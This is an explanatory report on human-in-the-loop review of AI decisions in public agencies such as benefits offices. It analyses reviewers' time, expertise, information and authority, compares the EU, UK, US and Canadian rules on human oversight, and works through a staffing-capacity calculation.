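# Human review requirements for AI in institutions that lack the capacity to supervise

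## What is a human-in-the-loop requirement, and what capacity does it presuppose?

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a person must review, or be able to stop or change, an AI system's decisions or recommendations. Governments apply such rules to systems that help decide who receives a welfare benefit, whom an employer interviews or whether a bank lends. The reviewer is the person who checks the system's outputs, the deployer is the organisation that uses the system, and the provider is the organisation that develops or sells it. If a benefits agency buys a fraud-detection model from a software firm, the agency is the deployer and the firm is the provider. An agency that builds its own model is both.

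A human-in-the-loop requirement protects people only if the deployer has the supervisory capacity to carry it out, meaning the time, expertise, information and authority to check the system. An invented but ordinary case helps show what each of these does.

### The officer and the recommendation

An AI system recommends that a benefits officer stop a claimant's payment because the claimant probably has undeclared earnings. The system matched the claim against tax records and found two wage payments in December where the claimant had declared one. The recommendation is wrong. The employer ran the January payroll early, before the holidays, and the benefit scheme counts wages in the month for which the employer owes them, so the claimant was right to declare only one payment. The officer can accept the recommendation with one click or reject it.

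To reject the recommendation, the officer has to read the wage records, know how the scheme treats early pay, and see that the recommendation is based only on those two payments. The officer also needs the authority to continue the scheme's payments.

*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that selects claims to Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review, and that the department says staff will make all decisions. The model does not decide whose payment to stop. The department also told a member of Parliament in a written answer (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026) that it uses no AI or machine-learning model to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. British practice therefore only partly resembles the invented officer's case. But the assurance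 that staff will decide is meaningful only to the extent that they can decide against the model.

### Where the person stands

Human-in-the-loop requirements differ in when the person gets involved. If an officer must approve each decision, no payment stops until the officer agrees. Under live monitoring, often called a human "on the loop", the system stops payments by itself while a supervisor watches and can halt it. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) treats both arrangements as contract terms a public buyer should specify, including the points at which a person may have to confirm or authorise.

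A monitoring supervisor and an approving officer catch different errors. The supervisor would notice if suspensions jumped from forty a day to four hundred, but would almost certainly miss the one claimant with the early wages. The officer might catch that claimant's case without knowing that four hundred others are in the same position.

When review follows a complaint, a person looks at the file only after the payment has stopped and the claimant has objected. The reviewer has one advantage, the claimant's own account of the wages, but sees only the cases of people who complain. Meanwhile, the claimant lives without the money. *Risky business*, by the British charity Child Poverty Action Group, describes suspensions during the DWP's risk-based fraud reviews. It notes the department's acknowledgement that some claimants struggle with English, which can delay the return of their benefit.

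In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, concentrates on checks made while a system is running, because a person can then still step in before an output takes effect. Gaube, Langer and colleagues define human oversight more broadly in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), as deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. They judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a signature on every case does not show that oversight is effective, since an agency could collect all the signatures without preventing any wrong suspensions.

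### Four things the officer needs

If the officer has only two minutes per claim, they can read the recommendation but not the wage records, and the easiest course is to accept. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that time pressure can even remove the power to act, because a reviewer may miss an option to override that lasts only a moment. In a benefits office, the equivalent is a recommendation that takes effect at midnight unless someone has objected.

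An officer who has a free afternoon but doesn't know the rule on early pay can review the case conscientiously and still approve the stop, because the records show two payments, which look like two jobs. The officer needs to know both the benefit rules and how this particular system tends to fail. The EDPS recommends that deployers train reviewers on examples of wrong recommendations, citing research in which direct exposure to failures reduced people's tendency to follow the machine. Reviewers who feel unqualified also defer more, so an officer without expertise may approve a wrong recommendation even after correctly suspecting a mistake.

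Even an officer with time and training may see only "high risk, 87%" on the screen. To test that figure, the officer would have to work through the whole claim again without knowing which part triggered the flag. More explanation helps only if it is the right kind. "Income inconsistent with declaration" accurately describes why the system flagged this claim, but it would lead most readers to the wrong conclusion. The EDPS warns that a coherent explanation can give reviewers false confidence in a flawed output.

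Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to reject an output. The officer may see exactly what went wrong but need a manager's signature and a written report to reject the output, and neither to approve it. Sterz and colleagues expect reviewers in this position to let some outputs stand when they doubt that they could justify the override. They also describe "pseudo-options", controls that seem to give a person influence but make no real difference, such as a broken stop button or an office that ignores the person's objections by default. In Polish job centres between 2014 and 2019, advisers had the formal power to change an algorithm's classification of job seekers, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged them from using it or forbade them to.

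Because the officer needs all four, a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Suppose, for example, that the officer has an 80% chance of finding the time to open the records, then an 80% chance of having the relevant information on the screen, and then an 80% chance of knowing what it means. The detection rate, which is the share of reviewed wrong outputs that the reviewer identifies, is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If the officer feels free to act on only four in five of the errors detected, the review prevents about 41% of wrong stops. Most wrong stops still go through, even though each step succeeds 80% of the time.

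Supervisory capacity is necessary for a working check but does not guarantee one, because an officer may have everything this four-part account requires and still not want to disagree. Sterz and colleagues list four somewhat different conditions for effective oversight: power to affect the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and "fitting intentions", meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk. Authority roughly corresponds to their condition about power, while information and expertise together supply the knowledge. Self-control and intentions concern the reviewer's attention and motives, which an institution influences (through dull work, long shifts or targets) but cannot simply provide. The EDPS sees a failure of intentions in Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments, where staff could in theory override decisions but management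 rewarded the volume of debt notices.

### Automation bias and nominal review

Even a willing officer with adequate time tends to drift towards agreeing with the system. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough independent checking. Sterz and colleagues, using a definition from earlier research, describe it as treating the output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". If the system is right about 98 claims in every 100, an officer who checks them all finds no error in 98 of them, so spending that effort elsewhere is reasonable, up to a point, and not necessarily lazy. The bias is therefore especially likely with systems that work well, and it harms the two claimants whose cases the system got wrong.

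When reviewers approve whatever the system proposes, the decision is legally a human's, but the system effectively makes it. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions influenced by a system's recommendations. It advises deployers whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it ran on its own.

Nominal review exists on paper but has little chance of changing a wrong output. Automation bias can cause it, but so will a two-minute review limit or a ban on overrides, however sceptical the officer is. Nominal review can also be worse than openly admitting that nobody checks. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. The officer's name is on the suspension, so the officer can be blamed when the claimant goes hungry over the holidays.

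### Reviewer, institution, regulator

An agency can employ able and honest reviewers and still lack capacity as an institution. Other people in the agency set the caseload that leaves the officer two minutes per claim, wrote the override procedure, and agreed with the provider what the screen would show.

Some of an institution's needs differ in kind from a reviewer's. The error about early pay would recur for every claimant whose employer ran payroll before the holidays, but each officer would see only one or two odd cases. Only someone who compares outcomes across thousands of claims would see a pattern. That person needs data, the skill to analyse it, some way to require the provider to fix the model, and the authority to switch the system off until it is fixed.

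New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) had a shortage at this level in 2026, though the case involved a change of procedure rather than an AI recommendation. A new law required some people on benefits to reconfirm their circumstances at least once every 52 weeks, and processing delays led to wrongful suspensions, as 1News reported in *Full video* (2026). The backlog arose because the ministry underestimated how much work the annual checks would involve, according to MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026). A separate gap in the legislation cut off winter energy payments to 16,270 pensioners. The ministry knew of that problem within two days but took months to act, according to Waatea News' *MSD Knew Within Two Days*. Better-trained caseworkers would have fixed neither problem, because the ministry had too few hours for the annual checks and failed to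 act on what it knew about the energy payments.

A regulator or auditor oversees the deployer and must determine whether the review is real. This body needs the same four things in another form: access to more than the agency's log, the expertise to interpret what it finds, enough staff to look at more than a handful of agencies, and the legal power to demand changes. The log may record five hundred approvals by one officer in a week without showing whether the officer reviewed them carefully.

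Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish between real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how a system behaves over time, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. Their compliance officer may work inside the deploying organisation, such as a hospital. But an outside regulator still matters because an institution that is short of capacity would need the same scarce people to discover the shortage.

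### The staffing paradox

Agencies often adopt AI because they are short of staff, and the same shortage leaves them too few people to review its output. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" for lack of resources. In New Zealand, the Public Service Association argued in *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) that cuts had left the Ministry of Social Development without the resources to monitor its growing use of automated decisions. The association is a trade union with an interest in protecting jobs, and the ministry's published explanation was poor planning. Both explanations could be true, because an agency with spare staff can cope with a bad forecast.

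The difficulty comes partly from how agencies count the savings. An AI system saves the time an officer would need to decide a claim unaided, minus the time needed to check the system's answer. If an unaided decision takes twenty minutes and a proper check takes fifteen, the system saves five. A manager who has promised the finance ministry savings of eighteen minutes per claim has left only two minutes for each check, whatever the rule on human review requires. The claims that reach a person may also get harder. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in a 1983 paper, which the EDPS quotes at length, that automation tends to leave people with the tasks that were hardest to automate.

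*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, takes this reasoning further. It argues that human review is workable for a narrow tool because the reviewer only has to judge whether one output makes sense in a wider context. General-purpose AI does the analysis itself, so a reviewer can find a mistake only by already knowing the right analysis or working it out from scratch. The promised savings then appear only to the extent that people check less, and the paper calls the usual hope of having both the savings and the checking "incoherent".

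*Fault Lines* (2026) reports a second-hand account, from interviews with people in the British public sector, of a social worker who had Microsoft's Copilot summarise an assessment. The summary brought up something completely different. She caught the error because she read the summary; if she hadn't, the client might have received the wrong care plan. But a summary saves a social worker the most time when she does not go back to the original.

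But "incoherent" is too strong as a general verdict, because checking an answer often takes less work than producing one. If the system in the benefits office cited the two wage payments and their dates, an officer who knew the rule could dismiss its recommendation in a minute or two. The argument is much stronger for omissions, because no citation points to a document the system left out, and a reviewer can find the gap only by reading the file.

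Not every agency that automates has a shrinking staff. In *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, Robles (2026) reported that US Department of Veterans Affairs officials told Congress AI would not replace human claims processors, but that Democrats worried about staffing levels and one member said some employees had reported incorrect information from the claims technology. In its answer to Parliament, the DWP listed investment in up to 3,000 additional counter-fraud staff. How much supervisory capacity such posts add depends on what managers ask the new staff to do, since an officer hired to clear more claims per day will not spend longer on any one claim.

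## What do the rules demand of reviewers and of the institutions that employ them?

Managers decide how long an officer spends on each claim, and the law restricts that choice very little. The main legal texts on human review come from the European Union, Britain, the United States and Canada. Most of them call for trained reviewers who can change an outcome, but none sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload.

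The EU's AI Act and the North American policies set rules for how institutions supervise a system. Data protection law in the EU and Britain instead attaches extra rights or restrictions to a decision when a person took too little part in it for it to count as a human one. A welfare agency in the EU may have to satisfy both kinds of rule for the same system.

### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its strictest requirements short of a ban on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. Annex III lists most of the high-risk uses that matter to public bodies. It includes systems that evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, or that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke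 or reclaim those benefits. It also covers hiring, credit scoring, asylum and much of policing. The system that wrongly recommended stopping a claimant's payment because of an early January payroll would almost certainly be high-risk.

A system remains high-risk even if an officer makes the final decision. Annex III sorts systems by intended use, and it covers systems that evaluate people as well as those that make decisions. Article 14, on human oversight, refers to systems that give "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons". That phrase would have nothing to apply to if human involvement took a system out of the high-risk category.

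Article 6(3) provides a narrower exception. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that sorts incoming letters by subject might qualify. The provider must still document that assessment before selling the system, as the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirm. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, so a model that scores claimants for fraud would not qualify, even if officers sign off on its recommendations.

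### What the provider must make possible

Article 14 is mainly a duty on the provider. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, either through features built into the product or through measures that the deployer will carry out. The people assigned to oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation, so that they can spot anomalies and unexpected performance;
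- stay aware of possible automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

This covers much of the information that a reviewer needs and some of the expertise, but it covers authority only in a technical sense. A provider that supplies a working "reject" button has met its obligation even if the office manager tells staff never to press it, as some managers in Polish job centres effectively did. The item on automation bias is also modest, because a reviewer can be aware of the tendency and still give in to it late in the day.

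Article 9(5) requires the provider, when reducing the risks of use, to consider the technical knowledge, experience, education and training it can expect the deployer to have, and the context in which the deployer will probably use the system. A firm that sells to small municipal offices therefore cannot design its warnings for data scientists. "Context" might include workload. If the provider knows that its customers clear a claim every few minutes, a check that takes fifteen minutes is arguably a design fault. But Article 9(3) limits these duties to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and the provider cannot fix an agency's shortage of officers by changing the design.

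Article 13 requires a system's instructions for use to describe the human oversight measures and to state the computing and hardware resources the system needs, its expected lifetime, and how often it needs maintenance. It does not require them to state how much staff time the system needs, so an agency may not learn from the instructions how many reviewers to employ.

### What the deployer must supply

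Article 26(2) requires deployers, such as the officer's employer, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A manager who forbids overrides would breach this duty, because a reviewer who is not allowed to reject an output lacks the necessary authority. An agency would also breach it by assigning oversight to a new recruit who has never learned the benefit rules.

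It is less clear whether a shortage of time breaches Article 26(2), because the Act does not define "support". An officer with two minutes for a fifteen-minute check is not supported in any ordinary sense of the word, as a claimant's lawyer would argue. The agency's lawyer would point to Article 26(3), which preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it carries out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. The claimant has the better argument, because this freedom lets the agency choose how to provide support, and it would be odd to read it as cancelling the duty to provide it. Still, neither paragraph gives a figure, so the agency makes the first judgement about how much time is enough until a court or regulator sets one.

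A minimum review time could also become binding through the instructions for use, which Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow. If a provider specified that reviewers need ten minutes with the full claim file, an agency that allowed only two would be violating the instructions. Providers have a commercial reason not to specify a minimum, since longer reviews would reduce the savings they use to sell the system.

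Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. The agency must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom the system is likely to affect, what could go wrong and how people will oversee it. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. An agency might state that the system will run every working day and that trained officers will check its recommendations, but the Article does not require it to say how many officers there will be. The European Commission's AI Office has to prepare a template questionnaire for these assessments and could include a question about the number of officers.

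A deployer that fails in its Article 26 duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover under Article 99. But each member state decides how far fines apply to its own public authorities, so a welfare agency in one country may face a penalty that its neighbour's agency does not. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine the EU's own institutions up to €750,000 for most breaches. Article 26(5) also requires any deployer to suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a serious risk as defined in Article 79. Having no reviewer in place does not automatically trigger this duty.

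### Two people for a face match

The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people, each with the necessary competence, training and authority, have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's logs must record who they were. The rule does not apply to checking that a traveller matches the photograph in their own passport.

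The word "separately" matters. Two reviewers who each catch half of all false matches would together catch three-quarters if they worked independently, because both would have to miss a false match for it to get through. If the second reviewer can see that a colleague has already confirmed the match and tends to agree, the pair may do little better than one person. The Act sets no minimum time for either review.

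The requirement also does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where people have perhaps the most to lose, if two-person verification is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A shop's security contractor might therefore need two reviewers where a border force needs only one. Police still may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the output of a system that identifies people from recorded footage. To search for a suspect with such a system, they generally need authorisation from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. However, a review by one trained officer under pressure could satisfy the rule against relying solely on the output.

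### When the EU duties start

As of December 2026, these oversight duties do not yet apply to any deployer. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July, and the changes were in force by the end of that month, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For systems listed in Annex III, the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

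The EU postponed its demands on deployers partly because the national authorities meant to enforce them were not ready. According to the recitals to the European Parliament and Council regulation, technical standards and guidance were also late, and keeping the old date would have raised the cost of compliance.

Many public bodies have even longer to comply. High-risk systems already on the market before the new duties begin are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design. For systems intended for public authorities, that exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The amendment kept the 2030 deadline but moved the cut-off date for the exemption, so more systems now qualify. The cut-off applies to a type and model of system, so if one unit was lawfully sold in time, later units of the same unchanged design also qualify. A city that buys an AI benefits system in 2028 could therefore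 have until August 2030 to comply if another city was already using the same model in November 2027.

The amendment also softened the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which has applied to providers and deployers of all AI systems since February 2025. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge people need to use AI systems sensibly. The original version required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of literacy among their staff. The new version requires measures "to support the development" of literacy and states that no one has to guarantee any specific level for any individual. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms most.

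The change is smaller than it looks for high-risk systems, because Article 26(2) will still require competent and trained reviewers. But until December 2027, Article 4 is the only part of the AI Act in force that deals with what a deployer's reviewers know. An agency could meet it with a short online course suited to the staff and the system, even if some officers who take it still cannot tell when the fraud model is wrong.

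### When does a human decision count as automated?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and does not depend on the AI Act's timetable. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision is solely automated if it is made without meaningful human involvement. The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

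The word "solely" in Article 22 gives institutions a reason to put a person in the process. If one officer's signature were enough to avoid the article, it would rarely apply. European data protection regulators ruled out that reading in guidelines they finalised in 2018. Oversight has to be more than "a token gesture", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not specify how long that takes, although considering all the data in a thick file will take longer than glancing at a score.

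In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated a score for how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a bank had refused to lend to her. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

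Under the ruling, an automated step can fall under the rules on automated decisions even when a person makes the final decision. The Court was concerned about a particular gap, in which the bank could not explain how SCHUFA had worked out the score and SCHUFA denied having decided anything. A welfare agency that runs its own model is responsible for both the score and the decision, so it has no such gap and courts may treat it differently. But any agency whose officers approve nearly everything still faces an awkward question about how strongly they rely on the score. A low override rate (the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or change) would not prove heavy reliance, because careful reviewers find little to reject when a system is accurate. The agency would need other evidence that its officers do more than agree.

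*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to Article 22 of the GDPR. Member states can limit or exclude GDPR fines for public bodies, as they can under the AI Act, so the largest penalties tend to fall on companies.

### Britain lets institutions choose

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The law firm Kingsley Napley dates the change to 5 February 2026. The old article largely prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects, while the new ones generally allow them with safeguards.

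Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22B restricts decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Under Article 22C, people affected by a significant solely automated decision must receive information about it and be able to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22D lets ministers make further regulations, including on what counts as meaningful involvement, so a government could set a minimum standard for reviewers without a new Act of Parliament.

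A British institution can therefore have a person review every decision properly, or accept that the decisions are solely automated and offer review to those who ask. In *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), DLA Piper describes meaningful involvement as a high bar, particularly for organisations with large volumes of applications, and expects many employers to accept that they are making automated decisions. This is a law firm's prediction, and no regulator has set a caseload limit. But it shows how workload can affect which British rules apply, since an employer without enough reviewers can classify its decisions as solely automated instead of hiring more.

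An agency that decides 10,000 claims a month would need 10,000 reviews for meaningful involvement, while the safeguards would require only as many as claimants request. An agency that relies on the safeguards at least admits that no one examines the other decisions, but a claimant who doesn't understand the letter, or is too ill to reply, gets no review. The rules are stricter for disability benefits, because the claims contain health data. A solely automated decision on these claims needs either the claimant's explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis together with a condition of substantial public interest. An agency that wrongly believed its officers' reviews were meaningful might be breaking this stricter rule.

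Regulators have found that kind of mistake in recruitment. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then Britain's data protection regulator, warns in *Key findings* that some employers may think their tools only support decisions when the tools are making them. Kingsley Napley's summary of the regulator's position is that token reviews and rubber-stamping are not enough.

### The British guidance on meaningful involvement

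The most detailed official account of what a reviewer must do is in the regulator's draft guidance of March 2026. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making) gives five criteria. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
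- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The criteria apply to every decision about a person, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as review. Under the guidance, organisations should also consider how far a decision relies on profiling, because reviewers find complex profiles hard to explain or challenge.

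The draft probably gives the right answer for the officer with two minutes. An officer who never opens the wage records has not taken the relevant data into account, so the agency would have made a solely automated decision. But the agency would reach that conclusion only by looking closely at what the officer did. The draft's own example of meaningful involvement is a human resources manager who reviews attendance data from an automated clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness. The example omits how long the manager spent on the data and how many warnings the manager had already handled that day.

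Spot checks fail the draft's test because they leave some decisions unchecked. An agency that used sampled review, examining one claim in ten with great care, might find more of the system's errors than one that approved every claim at a glance. But it would still be making solely automated decisions about the other nine, and it would owe those claimants the safeguards. The draft does not forbid sampling as an additional check, but an organisation cannot use the sample to claim that a person was involved in every decision.

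ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) covers the review a person can request afterwards. The reviewer needs authority and training similar to those in the first list, and access to the original facts and any new evidence the person supplies. In the early-payroll case, the claimant could use this review to send in a letter from the employer and have someone read it. The draft also tells organisations to track the results, because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system.

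An organisation has one month to act on such a request and can take two more if the request is complex or the person has made several. The deadline limits how long claimants wait, but it doesn't ensure that reviewers spend enough time on each file. If requests double and the number of staff stays the same, the easiest way to meet the deadline is to read each file faster.

Neither chapter mentions a number of cases per reviewer, a minimum reading time or a staffing level. The accompanying impact assessment, ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), estimates that reading and understanding the guidance will cost each organisation £111. It also lists costs for updating processes, keeping records and answering requests, but not for employing reviewers to examine decisions before they take effect. This is because the assessment counts only the costs that the guidance adds, and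 most of the cost of compliance comes from the law. The omission still leaves public bodies without an official estimate of the staff they need.

The same assessment cites a survey in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. The figures are self-reported and cover AI generally, so they do not show how many of the checks would meet the five criteria. The assessment describes oversight practice as uneven.

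The guidance is not final. The consultation ran from 31 March to 29 May 2026, and the previous version stays available until the new one is ready (ICO, 2026). The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). In mid-November, its report on online advertising still listed its products on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" (ICO, *AdTech 3.0*, 2026). The finished guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). Articles 22A to 22D are already binding, but the five criteria are only the regulator's provisional reading of them.

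### The United States and Canada

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21. Its strictest rules are for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of that category. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems. They must test a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators well enough to interpret its output and manage its risks, and provide suitable human oversight and a way to appeal.

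Unlike the AI Act, the memorandum directly requires an agency to safely discontinue a high-impact system if the agency does not meet the minimum practices for it. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice only after determining in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must also track waivers and report them to OMB.

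The Agriculture Department official who called a human in the loop "untenable" was describing the situation where these rules matter most. If a system there were high-impact, the department would have to find reviewers, justify a waiver or switch the system off. The waiver is the weak point in the rules, because an agency that has already cut its staff could argue that providing reviewers would hold up critical work. That argument would be easier to test if the memorandum set a minimum time per review.

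Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments. It covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it, so a department cannot avoid the directive by having a person approve the system's output. Before using a system, the department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four impact levels. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Training requirements also rise with the level.

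Grading the requirement this way saves reviewers for the most serious cases, which makes sense if reviewers are scarce. But the levels depend partly on how long an effect lasts and how easily it can be reversed, and a suspended benefit can usually be restored. A department might reasonably place such a system at the second level, where no person has to approve each suspension, even though a family may miss its rent before payments restart. At the higher levels, the directive makes a person responsible for the final decision but does not specify how long that person must spend on it. A department that fails to comply faces administrative consequences from within government.

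### Comparing the texts

The table compares what each text explicitly requires. "Authority" means the reviewer's power to change an outcome, and "time" means the minutes or staffing available for each review.

| Text | Time | Expertise | Authority | Binding? | If a component is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Not stated; "necessary support" may include it | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2 December 2027; by 2 August 2030 for public authorities' older systems | Possible fines; member states decide how far these reach public bodies |
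| EU GDPR, Article 22 | No | Only in regulators' guidelines | Only in regulators' guidelines | The article is; the guidelines are not | The decision may count as solely automated and need a legal exception |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | No | Not stated; "meaningful" may include it | Not stated; "meaningful" may include it | Yes, since 5 February 2026 | The decision may count as solely automated; safeguards apply, with tighter limits for sensitive data |
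| UK draft guidance, March 2026 | No; it sets only when the review must happen | Yes | Yes | No | The regulator may treat the decision as solely automated |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | No | Yes | Broadly, through human oversight and intervention | Yes, for federal agencies | The agency must stop using the system or obtain a waiver |
| Canada's directive | No | Yes, rising with the impact level | Yes, at the two higher levels | Yes, for federal departments | Administrative measures within government |

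The table supports the claim that time is the component least often required. None of the six texts requires it explicitly, while four require expertise and three clearly require authority. Six texts are a small sample, and they are not independent, since the UK guidance interprets the UK articles and both derive from the GDPR. The count also leaves out what a court might infer. A duty to consider all the relevant data implies enough time to read it. An agency that allowed ten seconds per file would struggle to defend itself under any of these texts, but one that allowed ten minutes for a check that properly takes fifteen would find it much easier.

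There is good reason not to write a fixed review time into a statute. A recommendation based on two wage payments might take one or two minutes to check, while an asylum file might take a day. A single figure would be too high for the first and far too low for the second, and agencies would tend to treat it as a target. Ben Green's survey of human oversight policies raises a wider doubt about whether people can perform the oversight that such rules assign to them.

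But legislators can require enough staff without setting a number, and the AI Act does so elsewhere. Article 28(7) requires the national authorities that approve and monitor the bodies certifying high-risk systems to have "an adequate number of competent personnel". People can disagree about what is adequate, but the wording at least makes the number of staff a legal question. The Act places no such duty on the agency that employs the benefits officer.

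## How many decisions can a given staff properly review?

An agency does not need a statute to work out how many reviewers are adequate. The time its reviews take must not exceed the time its reviewers have:

*decisions × share reviewed × minutes per review ≤ reviewers × available minutes per reviewer*

All the figures must cover the same period, such as a year, and "available minutes" means time for checking cases, after leave, training and meetings. If the reviews require more minutes than are available, the agency can hire more reviewers, review a smaller share of decisions, use the system for fewer decisions or shorten each review. An agency that doesn't choose tends to end up with shorter reviews, because they need no budget or announcement.

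### A worked example

At a hypothetical benefits agency, an AI system makes 120,000 recommendations a year to stop or continue a payment. Five reviewers each have 1,500 hours a year to check them. That is 450,000 minutes in total, or 3.75 minutes per recommendation.

A proper check, in which the reviewer opens the wage records and applies the benefit rules, takes 20 minutes. The team can therefore check 22,500 cases this way, or 18.75% of the total. The agency would need 27 reviewers to check every case.

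Suppose that 4% of the recommendations, or 4,800, are wrong. If the reviewers check 22,500 cases chosen at random, they will see about 900 of these errors and, at a detection rate of 70%, catch about 630. The other 4,170 go through, about 270 because the reviewers overlook them and 3,900 because nobody checks those cases.

### Brief checks or thorough ones?

The agency could instead have its reviewers spend 3.75 minutes on every case. They would catch more than 630 errors if their detection rate exceeded about 13% (630 divided by 4,800). That is a low threshold, but whether a brief check meets it depends on how quickly a reviewer starts to find errors.

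*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), a mathematical model of offices where people review AI output, assumes that each extra minute of review catches fewer errors than the minute before. If that is true from the first minute, brief review of everything always catches more errors than thorough review of a random sample. For example, if review cannot find a fifth of the errors and a 20-minute check finds 70%, the paper's formula gives a detection rate of about 26% for a 3.75-minute check, so the reviewers would catch about 1,240 errors.

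But a reviewer may find nothing in the first few minutes of a check. If opening and reading the wage records takes five minutes, a reviewer with 3.75 minutes won't discover that an employer ran the January payroll early. Thoroughly reviewing a sample of cases catches more errors of this kind than brief checks, which catch almost none.

Patent offices provide evidence on how having less time affects human review, though the work involves no AI and examiners have hours per file instead of minutes. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used data on 1.4 million US applications decided between 2002 and 2012 to follow individual examiners through promotions that reduced the hours allowed per application. For an application about artificial intelligence, an examiner at the lowest grade in the study had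 45.1 hours and one at the highest had 23.4.

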